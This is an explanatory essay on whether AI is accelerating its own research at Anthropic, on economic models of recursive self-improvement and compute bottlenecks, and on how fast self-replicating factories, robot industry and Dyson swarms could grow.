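The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated overall that the pace had roughly doubled, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

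METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but could not explain why it had lasted. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the extra progress, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

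Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Chan and Huamani caution in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that software can grade. They add that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been faster than the data suggest, in which case the recent change is smaller than it looks. METR's researchers also disagreed about some of the evidence.

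Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported much larger gains. In informal polls, they said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because staff gave them little thought and partly because faster individuals do not make the whole company equally fast.

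The two figures could both be right if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose it makes 55 per cent of a project 12 times faster and leaves the other 45 per cent unchanged. The whole project then goes about twice as fast. Even if the first part took no time, the project would go only 2.2 times as fast.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

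Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up rose quickly in the autumn. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated it at 1.5 or more in its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 in its report on Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

Anthropic said in August that its models were below its early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its forecasts for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current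 ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

### A faster pace is not yet a runaway

A company that doubles its research pace once and then stays at the new pace has gained a great deal, but it is not in an intelligence explosion. An explosion would require a value above 1 for Burtsev's reproduction number *R*, which compares the boost to later research with the growing difficulty of that research.

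His model also accounts for gains that don't reach the next system. An AI system may produce good ideas faster than people can review them, or than the company can test them and build them into the next model. Suppose an improvement could boost later research by twice as much as the difficulty has grown. If 40 per cent of that boost reaches the next system, *R* is 0.8 and the effect fades, but if 60 per cent does, *R* is 1.2 and the effect grows, even though the AI is no cleverer. Adding researchers or computers can speed up progress without changing *R*.

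Burtsev illustrates this with five scenarios that differ only in the strength of the feedback. He sets a ceiling on capability and places broadly competent AI at 50 per cent of it and far more capable AI at 80 per cent. He assumes that broadly competent AI would take 24 years to reach without feedback.

| Feedback | Behaviour of *R* | Years to broadly competent AI | Further years to far more capable AI |
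|---|---|---|---|
| None | Zero | 24 | 72 |
| Weak | Always below 1 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Moderate | Slightly above 1 for a time | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Strong | Well above 1, then falls | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | Far above 1, then falls | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody has measured the quantities that determine *R*. But they show that a speed-up alone is little evidence that feedback is amplifying itself. In the second row, feedback brings the later milestone forward by 22 years without ever amplifying itself. In the third, *R* rises only slightly above 1 and falls back before broadly competent AI arrives, so an observer might not notice.

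The loop may also run through several companies. Suppose each improvement at one of two laboratories leads to 0.8 of a further improvement there and 0.3 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain a runaway alone, but if both improve, each round of improvements is 1.1 times as large as the last. Secrecy can therefore weaken the loop by reducing how much one laboratory's progress helps the other. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that revealing what drove the speed-up could help other companies go faster.

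### Whether chips hold AI researchers back

Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which takes chips. If AI supplies a million new researchers but no new chips, those researchers may spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution (σ) to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by helping researchers choose better experiments or design smaller ones. If σ is below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress however many researchers there are.

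The table shows how much total research effort rises when the number of researchers increases and the chips stay the same, assuming both inputs start with equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

With σ at 0.5, the effort can at most double. An intelligence explosion without more chips would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find as AI improved, and in that case human researchers could have started one by themselves. With σ above 1, λ must exceed β, as in the power-law model. With σ at exactly 1, λ multiplied by the researchers' share of the work must exceed β. The earlier example, with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, meets the condition if σ is above 1 but not if σ is 1 and chips account for half the work.

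Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper over that period while researchers' pay rose. If companies can easily replace people with chips, they should have shifted heavily towards chips. From 27 yearly observations, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, meaning that when researchers became twice as expensive relative to computing, companies used about six times as much computing per researcher. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

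But chip operations may be the wrong unit to count. As the leading models grow, experiments have to grow with them to be convincing, so each one gets more expensive even as computing gets cheaper. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

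The second result is the weaker one. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs the analysis compares. Another estimate puts experiments at about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, which would make the ratio of research to training compute nine to one instead of one to three. An error of the same size every year would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time could make both results wrong.

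Even perfect data from before 2025 could only show how well human researchers make up for a shortage of chips. AI might be better than humans at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. The shortage would ease if that skill kept improving, but otherwise the millions of extra researchers would still have to wait to use the same machines.

The worldwide supply of chips is also growing, by about 3.3 times a year. Better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, which partly eases the bottleneck, but only as fast as companies can build chip factories and data centres. Local opposition can also slow construction, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

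METR is more optimistic about the near term. It found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. However, its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

### How strong the loop is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to put a number on the whole loop. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no increase in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. In their model this requires

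return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1.

For the first term, they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. For the third term, they use the historical relationship between computing and ECI scores, in which doubling algorithmic efficiency corresponds to a gain of about 4.5 ECI points.

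The remaining middle term is how much those 4.5 points increase research effort. For acceleration to sustain itself, they must at least double it, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence on this term, so Cunningham and colleagues use surveys. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Over the same period, the company's models gained about 16 points, judging by Opus 4.8's score. A fourfold gain over 16 points is growth of 9 per cent per point, which is below 15 per cent.

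The result depends heavily on which survey one uses. The table puts several reported gains through the same calculation.

| Reported productivity gain | Who reported it | Gain per ECI point | Strength of the loop (1 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Technical workers, low end | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times | Technical workers, high end | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | Anthropic staff with Mythos Preview | 9% | 0.56 |
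| 12 times | Anthropic staff with an unreleased model | At most 17% | At most 1 |

The figure in the last row is an upper limit because the unreleased model is better than Opus 4.8, so the gain covers more than 16 points. All the figures are probably too high, since people tend to overstate their gains and their own work is only part of research. But they are also averages over a period in which AI became steadily more useful. Anthropic's staff reported twice the benefit after moving from one model to the next. If those reports were accurate and the two models were less than about 4.5 points apart, that step alone would have met the threshold.

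The return to research is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, and the 9 per cent from the fourfold survey would exceed it. Their conclusion that the loop was not yet strong enough is therefore a best guess with little margin, and they expect the middle term to keep rising.

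Naam is much more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, because improving AI meets diminishing returns at every step. He used his own model, but in the table's terms his range corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, close to the lowest survey result. One of his arguments was that overall AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's data have since weakened that argument, at least for Anthropic, although the evidence of acceleration depends most on models the public has not seen.

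*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose contributors include Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, concludes that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Automation could add the equivalent of millions more, and better AI could then enlarge this workforce further. The review and Naam agree that ideas get harder to find and that AI will do more of the research. They differ mainly on how much extra research effort a given gain in AI capability provides.

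Copying is the hardest part of that term to judge. Naam argues in a second article, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, that running many AI agents in parallel solves problems sooner but does little to help solve harder ones. In the experiments he examines, the benefit of extra agents on hard problems shrinks very quickly and may stop. If that holds for AI research, a million copies would add far less than a million researchers. Naam accepts that the evidence is thin, and new ways of dividing up a problem could change the result.

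*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, summarises two further arguments. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has become more expensive, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. Persistence may uncover many overlooked improvements in both fields. But an AI can check a proof without training a new model, whereas many ideas about AI need an experiment, so the comparison works best for the parts of AI research that need few resources to test.

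### Gains that stay in one place

AI will probably improve some AI research tasks much faster than others. Suppose two processes each use half the computing needed to train a model. If AI eliminated the computing needed for one of them, training would still need half as much computing as before, and no further work on that process would help. Some processes are also close to their limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves whatever is easiest to test and then slows down until it can work on the rest.

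They also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI from the broad ones useful elsewhere. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could become far better at optimising algorithms, writing software and proving theorems, which all give quick and clear feedback, while improving only slowly at messier work. METR's measurements can't rule this out, because its index mostly covers tasks that use the narrow abilities.

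There is also little sign yet of a wider effect. In a survey of more than 5,000 business executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three.

A narrow acceleration might still spread to other fields. An AI used only to improve test scores could discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce. Until something like that happens, the first three steps of the popular version of the argument could happen inside data centres without making machines much better at running a mine or a factory.

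## Whether machines can build everything they are made of

An AI that improves its own code can run on computers that somebody else made, but a self-copying industry has to dig up ore, refine it, shape it into parts and assemble the parts into more of the same equipment. How fast it can grow depends on its closure, meaning how much of itself it can supply without imports.

### The last few per cent

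The world economy has full closure, since it makes every machine it uses. A factory small enough to land on the Moon would have to manage with far fewer machines. Freitas and Zachary (1981) break the problem into several tests. The factory must obtain the right matter, energy and information. It must also make every kind of part, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. If it makes ball bearings at half the required rate, it can't copy itself on schedule.

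Closure measured by mass can look impressive when the missing items are light. Studies from around 1980 concluded that space factories could make 90 to 96 per cent of what they needed. The rest, which engineers called "vitamin parts", included microchips, bearings and precision instruments. Suppose a 100-tonne factory makes 95 per cent of itself and the number of factories doubles every year. The first copy needs 5 tonnes of imports, the tenth round of copying needs 2,560 tonnes, and the twentieth needs 2.6 million. Local production cuts the freight bill by 95 per cent, which would be commercially very valuable, but deliveries of the remaining 5 per cent still have to double every year.

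The missing parts are hard to make locally because every machine added to fill a gap has parts of its own, some of which the factory can't make either. If each kind of part adds an average of 0.5 new kinds to the list, a design with 1,000 kinds grows to 2,000 and stops. At 0.9 new kinds it grows to 10,000, at 0.99 to 100,000, and at 1 or more it never stops. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980), in *Self-replicating systems*, a NASA memorandum, argued that the list has to end because all existing machines together contain a finite number of kinds of part. That is true, but it only shows that a complete set of machines exists, as the world economy already does, and not that such a set would fit on a rocket.

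Rare elements cause a separate difficulty. For each element, Freitas and Zachary calculated

soil needed per kilogram of factory = share of the element in the factory ÷ (share in the soil × fraction recovered).

Lunar soil is about 13 per cent iron, so at the assumed recovery rate of 93 per cent, a factory that was half iron would need only 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory to supply the iron. The soil contains only 14 parts per million of copper. If just 1 per cent of the factory were copper, the robots would have to process about 750 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of factory they built.

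A factory made from the same 84 elements as American industry would need almost 3,000 kilograms of soil, while one designed around 18 elements would need 45. In every case examined, 2 to 14 kilograms was enough for more than 90 per cent closure, so most of the digging would be for the last 10 per cent. The best remedy is to design the factory to work without the scarce elements. For instance, the lunar factory that Freitas and Zachary describe uses aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt.

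### Two designs from 1980

That factory came out of a 1980 NASA summer study, whose results Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) edited as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) described a more ambitious machine that would copy itself at other stars.

| | Lunar factory | Interstellar probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the seed that lands | 100 tonnes | 443 tonnes |
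| What it has to produce | Another 100 tonnes of factory | A probe of 560,000 tonnes and 10.1 million tonnes of fuel |
| Time required | One working year | 500 years to build a factory, then 500 years per probe |
| Imports after landing | Perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of its mass | None |

On the Moon, robots would level the ground, melt soil into a floor of basalt slabs and put up a roof of solar cells. Other robots would feed soil to chemical plants, which would use acid to separate it into useful materials. Casting machines and lasers would turn these into parts, and robots would assemble the parts into machines. The whole seed would cover a disc 120 metres across.

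The team assumed a one-year copying time as a trial value, then estimated that the equipment required would weigh 63 to 146 tonnes, including 15 to 76 tonnes for the chemical plants. Freitas and Gilbreath describe these numbers as crude and the design as a proof of principle. The design allots 3 tonnes to making electronics, which looks especially optimistic today. One of ASML's latest chip-printing machines weighs about 150 tonnes, more than the entire seed. A lunar factory could use older and simpler chips, but it would then need more of them or have to accept less capable robots.

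The study's growth forecast is also less dramatic than it sounds. In the forecast, output reaches about a million tonnes a year after ten years and roughly matches all human industry after eighteen. These are working years, and each takes two calendar years in the study's table, presumably because a solar-powered factory is idle during the two-week lunar night. The forecast also assumes that all the factories work together on each new copy and lose nothing through crowding or coordination. If each factory builds its own copy instead, output is 51,200 tonnes a year after ten working years and 13 million after eighteen, compared with the forecast's 3.7 billion.

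Freitas and Gilbreath thought full closure was possible in principle but that importing the last 5 to 10 per cent might be cheaper. Freitas's probe could not import anything. He enlarged Daedalus, a British design for a spacecraft that would fly past Barnard's Star, so that it could stop there after a voyage of about fifty years. The probe's seed would land on a moon of a giant planet and build a factory, while balloons in the planet's atmosphere collected helium-3 and deuterium for fuel. To fuel one new probe in 500 years, the balloons would have to collect about 20,000 tonnes a year.

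If travel time is ignored, the first new probe appears after 1,000 years and others follow every 500. If every probe succeeds, their number grows like the Fibonacci sequence and doubles about every 720 years. Freitas estimated the seed's composition from what American industry consumed between 1972 and 1976, and said his aim was to show that such a machine was plausible. His calculation gives a consistent budget of mass and fuel, but does not test whether 443 tonnes of machinery could make everything on the list.

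### Starting with a partial copy

Later engineers have looked for ways to avoid landing a complete industry all at once. In *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, the planetary scientist Philip Metzger and his colleagues estimate how much equipment the Moon would need before industry there could expand by itself, and they think the launch costs could be low. They start with machines that can make only a share of their own parts, and increase that share as the colony grows. Most of the new technology this plan requires is in robotics and 3D printing.

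This works if the closure gap shrinks as quickly as the colony grows. A 10-tonne colony that initially imports 40 per cent of what it adds needs 4 tonnes from Earth to double. If the gap then halves with each doubling, the second doubling adds 20 tonnes and again needs 4 from Earth, as does every later doubling. After ten doublings the colony weighs about 10,000 tonnes, of which 50 came from Earth, including the original 10. If the gap stays at 40 per cent, the total from Earth is about 4,100 tonnes. But for the gap to keep halving, the colony must make more than 99.9 per cent of what it adds in the tenth doubling, so it still has to make the hardest parts itself eventually.

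Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is stricter about the final goal. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, he points out that a self-replicating factory has to make all its components and every tool used to make them. He starts from a 72-kilogram NASA payload designed to extract water ice and produce oxygen from lunar soil. In 2018, NASA cancelled the rover mission that was to carry it.

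Working hardware is far behind the designs, and nobody has yet built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself from raw materials. In the 1950s several scientists built simple devices that could assemble copies of themselves, but only from ready-made pieces in a carefully prepared setting. In 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc announced a factory in which robots would make robots, with about 100 human supervisors. In 2008 RepRap, a 3D printer developed at the University of Bath, printed the plastic parts for another RepRap, but people still bought the motors and electronics and put it together. A NASA experiment on Mars made 122 grams of oxygen from the planet's atmosphere between 2021 and 2023.

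### How fast robots could multiply on Earth

On Earth, self-copying industry could begin with existing factories. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect people to do the physical work at first, with AI directing them through phones and sensors. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better individual work would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and former office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Robots would then take over the physical work, and a whole network of factories would copy itself, even though no single robot could.

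Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of copying in two ways, both of which assume present-day machinery and abundant AI to run it. One compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so it takes about two years to add as much value as they are worth. Replacing human workers would add costs, but automated factories could run all night. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could cut the time by a further factor of two to four, to a year or less.

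The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the normal pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its price in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years, because the robots would soon fill the existing factories, and building new ones quickly is expensive. Replacing the human engineers and managers with AI might halve that time.

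Both methods give estimates of about a year, although the final estimate in the appendix containing the calculations is "a few years". Davidson and Hadshar present the work as a rough note and put less weight on the second method. Giving it less weight seems right, because it values the robot's work at human wages, which would fall if robots became plentiful. It also calculates how long a robot would take to earn the price of another, which is not the same as how long robots would take to make one. For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

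Experience could shorten the doubling time. In most industries, costs halve after one to ten doublings of production. Davidson and Hadshar expect one to five for robots. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make them twice as fast. The Earth might have enough sunlight to run 100 trillion humanoid robots. That is a billion times as many as people have built so far, and reaching it would take about thirty doublings. The table shows how a doubling time that starts at one year would change as the number of robots grows to that limit.

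| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Doubling time at the Earth's limit | Time taken to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 10 years |
| 3, as in the economy as a whole | 9 hours | 6 years |
| 1 | Less than a second | 2 years |

The last row is impossible, and it arises because the cost curve has no minimum generation time. Davidson and Hadshar therefore look to animals for a limit. They take a doubling time of days or weeks as the fastest plausible, since rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies within days. They also warn that any essential machine or building that gets cheaper more slowly than robots do will hold back the rest.

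To reach those speeds, Davidson and Hadshar rely on nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. They expect it to follow robot factories, because small things are quicker to build and can take in more material for their size. Algae show that living things can copy themselves quickly from simple ingredients, since they grow from sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals, and some double within a day. They are a better comparison than fruit flies, which eat food that other organisms have made, much as von Neumann's machine picked finished parts out of its surroundings. Nobody knows how to get anything like algae to build a power station. The one-year estimate doesn't depend on this step, though Davidson and Hadshar think an early breakthrough in nanotechnology could make even the first doublings faster.

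### An economy that reinvests everything

A single average for manufacturing could hide a supplier that grows much more slowly than the rest. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tries to rule this out with input-output tables, the American government's record of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He combines the tables with data on how much equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out. In his model, robots and computing replace all human labour, and both are treated as industries that need supplies themselves.

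A one-industry version shows how the calculation works. Suppose that $100 of yearly output uses up $50 of materials and energy, and that replacing worn-out equipment takes another $5. That leaves $45 for expansion. If producing $100 a year requires $75 of buildings and machines, then

growth rate = (100 − 50 − 5) ÷ 75 = 60 per cent a year.

With continuous compounding, output doubles in about 1.2 years. With 400 industries, the calculation must find the mix in which all of them can grow at the same rate without any running short of supplies. Von Neumann worked out how to do this too. The resulting economy makes mostly machinery, metals, energy and buildings, and few consumer goods.

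In *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, the technical version, Binder gets a doubling time of 1.2 years if factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency, and nine months if they never stop. This allows for an average wait of six months before new buildings can be used. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take about 20 months. All these figures are based on 2017 production methods. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, he lets methods adapt, for example by putting up cheaper buildings that don't last as long, and his central estimate falls to between four and eight months.

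Growth would start more slowly, because the existing economy has few robots and makes the wrong mix of goods. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a fixed share of the old economy's output. The automated sector matches the old economy after 4.3 years if that share is 10 per cent, the sector grows by 60 per cent a year, and each dollar of yearly output needs $2 of capital. Cutting the share to 5 per cent delays this by only about a year, since most of the automated sector's growth comes from reinvesting its own output. In Binder's fuller model, electricity supply takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

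The agreement between Binder's results and those of Davidson and Hadshar is weaker support than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest their first method, and both calculations depend on how much American industry produces per dollar of capital. Binder does add evidence that the loop works across hundreds of industries. But he leaves out foreign trade, which in effect assumes that the United States could make everything it now imports by similar methods. This assumption about closure is a large one in the case of advanced chips.

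### Energy, ore, chips and permits

Solar power limits growth because a panel takes time to generate the energy needed to make another. If this takes a year, counting the energy for all the materials and equipment, an economy that put all its energy into panels could double its supply in about eight months. If half the energy went to other uses, doubling would take nearly seventeen months. Binder applies the same reasoning to every industry in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* and finds that energy limits growth the most. Without fossil fuels, he expects the economy to double in closer to two years than one. He also accepts a reader's objection that four hours of battery storage would not make solar power reliable, and that more could be expensive. This would add perhaps a year to each doubling, but doesn't overturn his forecast.

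Even a large rise in mining costs does little harm in Binder's fast-growing economy, because mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output. But this argument weakens as growth forces mines to use poorer ore, as copper shows. Mines now work ore that is about 0.5 per cent copper. Binder estimates that an economy twice the present size would have to use 0.37 per cent ore, and one ten times the size 0.15 per cent. Below about 0.1 per cent, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Cheap oil would run out even earlier, by the time the economy had grown about fourfold.

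A tenfold expansion is little more than three doublings. The new industry would have to replace copper with aluminium and oil with electricity within a few years, while still doubling. Substitutes exist for most uses, and Binder expects new technology to arrive by then, but a calculation based on 2017 methods can't show how smoothly the change would go. Davidson and Hadshar add that capable machines can be made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen, citing the human body as proof. That holds on Earth, but ordinary lunar soil contains so little hydrogen that a machine with the same proportion of it as a human body would take nearly 2,000 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, unless the machines could mine ice near the poles.

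Chip plants are the most disputed bottleneck. In the discussion below *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, a reader argued that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be very hard because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could compensate for long delays by building extra plants. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive changes his estimate of the growth rate only a little, but he had not studied the chip industry separately.

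His reply is good on cost and reasonable on delay. In the one-industry example, a two-year wait for every new building and machine lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.2, but growth is still explosive by historical standards. The reply is less convincing about parts that only one or two companies know how to make, because the tables measure dollar value, and a missing cheap part can stop a factory as completely as a missing expensive one.

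Some jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That would allow more than four doublings, if the workers could learn the job and lived close enough to do it.

Binder argues that a ban in one place would send the factories to a neighbouring one, and that rivalry between countries would put those that held back at a disadvantage. According to a summary of his interview with Forethought, roughly yearly doubling is possible even under heavy regulation. The tables reflect the cost of complying with American rules in 2017, but not the years a project can lose waiting for a permit or the projects that never receive one. Rivalry is a strong reason to doubt that every country would refuse the factories forever, but it is little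 help in predicting when the first would allow them. A willing country would also need chips and machine tools, so the governments whose companies supply them could still delay it.

### How large a seed would have to be

Binder's method can estimate how fast a complete industry could copy itself, but not how small one could be, because it assumes that every plant works equally well at any size. Real equipment has a minimum size. For example, the smallest practical version of the acid plant in NASA's design weighed about a tonne. Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" was unknown, and neither they nor Binder gives an estimate.

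The planned orbital data centres would not solve this problem, because their parts would still come from Earth. Industrial growth on Earth might solve it by allowing a larger seed. If industry doubled ten times, launching a 100,000-tonne seed would take the same share of its output as launching a 100-tonne one does today. The larger seed could include a chip plant, spare machine tools and a stock of rare elements, so it could reach full closure with much less engineering ingenuity.

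## How fast machines could spread through the solar system and the galaxy

A factory that can make all its own parts still needs energy and raw material, and beyond Earth it has to travel to reach them. Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013) gives the most detailed calculation of how fast machines could spread under those limits. They argue that self-replicators could take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into solar collectors. Six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to send probes to hundreds of millions of galaxies.

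### Turning Mercury into solar collectors

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star to use all its light. His example was a shell two to three metres thick, made from Jupiter's material. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) recounts that he soon explained that a solid shell was mechanically impossible and that he meant many separate objects in orbit. Such a Dyson swarm can start small, because the first collectors supply power for making the rest.

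Armstrong and Sandberg apply this loop to Mercury, which is rich in metal and close to the Sun. Machines mine the surface and throw material into space with electromagnetic launchers. Factories turn it into collectors, which beam power back to the mines. The calculation has five assumptions:

- the project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury;
- a third of the sunlight reaching the collectors becomes useful power;
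- a tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, while processing and losses take the rest;
- material needs five years to become working collectors in the right orbit;
- half of the planet is suitable material.

The first round shows how fast the loop grows. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre of collectors receives about 9 billion watts of sunlight. About 3 billion watts become usable power, and 300 million end up lifting rock. Lifting a kilogram takes about 9 million joules, so the machines launch about 33 kilograms a second, or about 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that material makes about 670 square kilometres of new collectors, at the 3.9 kilograms per square metre that Armstrong and Sandberg allow.

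On these assumptions, Mercury would be used up after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. Processing the final loads would take another five years, so the swarm would be complete after about 36 years. Its area would have to double 55 times to grow from one square kilometre to the 42 quadrillion needed to surround the Sun, an average of one doubling every eight months. That rate is within the range Binder estimates for automated industry on Earth, but the swarm would have to sustain it through all 55 doublings.

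Armstrong and Sandberg say the details matter little as long as the loop works. For example, starting with a first array of one square metre instead of one square kilometre would add only about 13 years. The doubling time matters much more. In a popular version from the source notes of the animation channel Kurzgesagt, surrounding the Sun takes about 60 doublings and might be finished within a decade if collectors take a month to build. The number of doublings is about right, but nobody knows whether a month is realistic.

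### Waste heat and the weight of a swarm

Near the end of the project, the mines on Mercury would be using a large share of the Sun's output, and most of that energy would end up as heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, works out how hot the planet would get. A surface of area *A* that has to radiate power *P* settles at the temperature

*T* = (*P* / σ*A*)^¼

where σ here is a physical constant. If all the Sun's power turned into heat on Mercury, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvins (degrees Celsius counted from absolute zero). The most heat-resistant material the post considers melts at around 4,000.

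The post's method therefore limits the power the mines can use. The table assumes that half the power on the planet lifts material and the other half becomes heat.

| Highest tolerable surface temperature | Time to lift all of Mercury at that limit |
|---|---|
| 4,000 K, where the toughest materials melt | 53 years |
| 3,000 K, where iron and rock boil | 170 years |
| 2,000 K, where iron and rock melt | 850 years |
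| 1,000 K | 14,000 years |

The mines would reach the limit after about two decades. If only a tenth of the power is used for lifting, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, these times could be up to nine times longer. The 31-year figure is therefore probably much too short for Mercury.

The objection is weaker against Dyson swarms in general, because smaller bodies are easier to cool. A ball of rock with a tenth of Mercury's radius has a hundredth of Mercury's surface area for radiating heat, but taking it apart needs only a hundred-thousandth of the energy. The post therefore suggests moving on to asteroids. The asteroid belt has less than 1 per cent of Mercury's mass, so this works only if the collectors are much lighter than 3.9 kilograms per square metre.

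Collectors orbiting the Sun could be made of very light foil. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) puts the minimum at about 0.8 grams per square metre, since sunlight would push anything lighter away from the Sun. Enough of this foil to surround the Sun at Earth's distance would weigh about 2×10²⁰ kilograms, less than a tenth of the asteroid belt. Working collectors would also need wiring and structure, and the lightest might need steering. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) finds that reflecting discs can hold their orbits without steering if the push of sunlight is weak enough compared with gravity. Stacking the orbits in parallel planes could reduce the risk of collisions.

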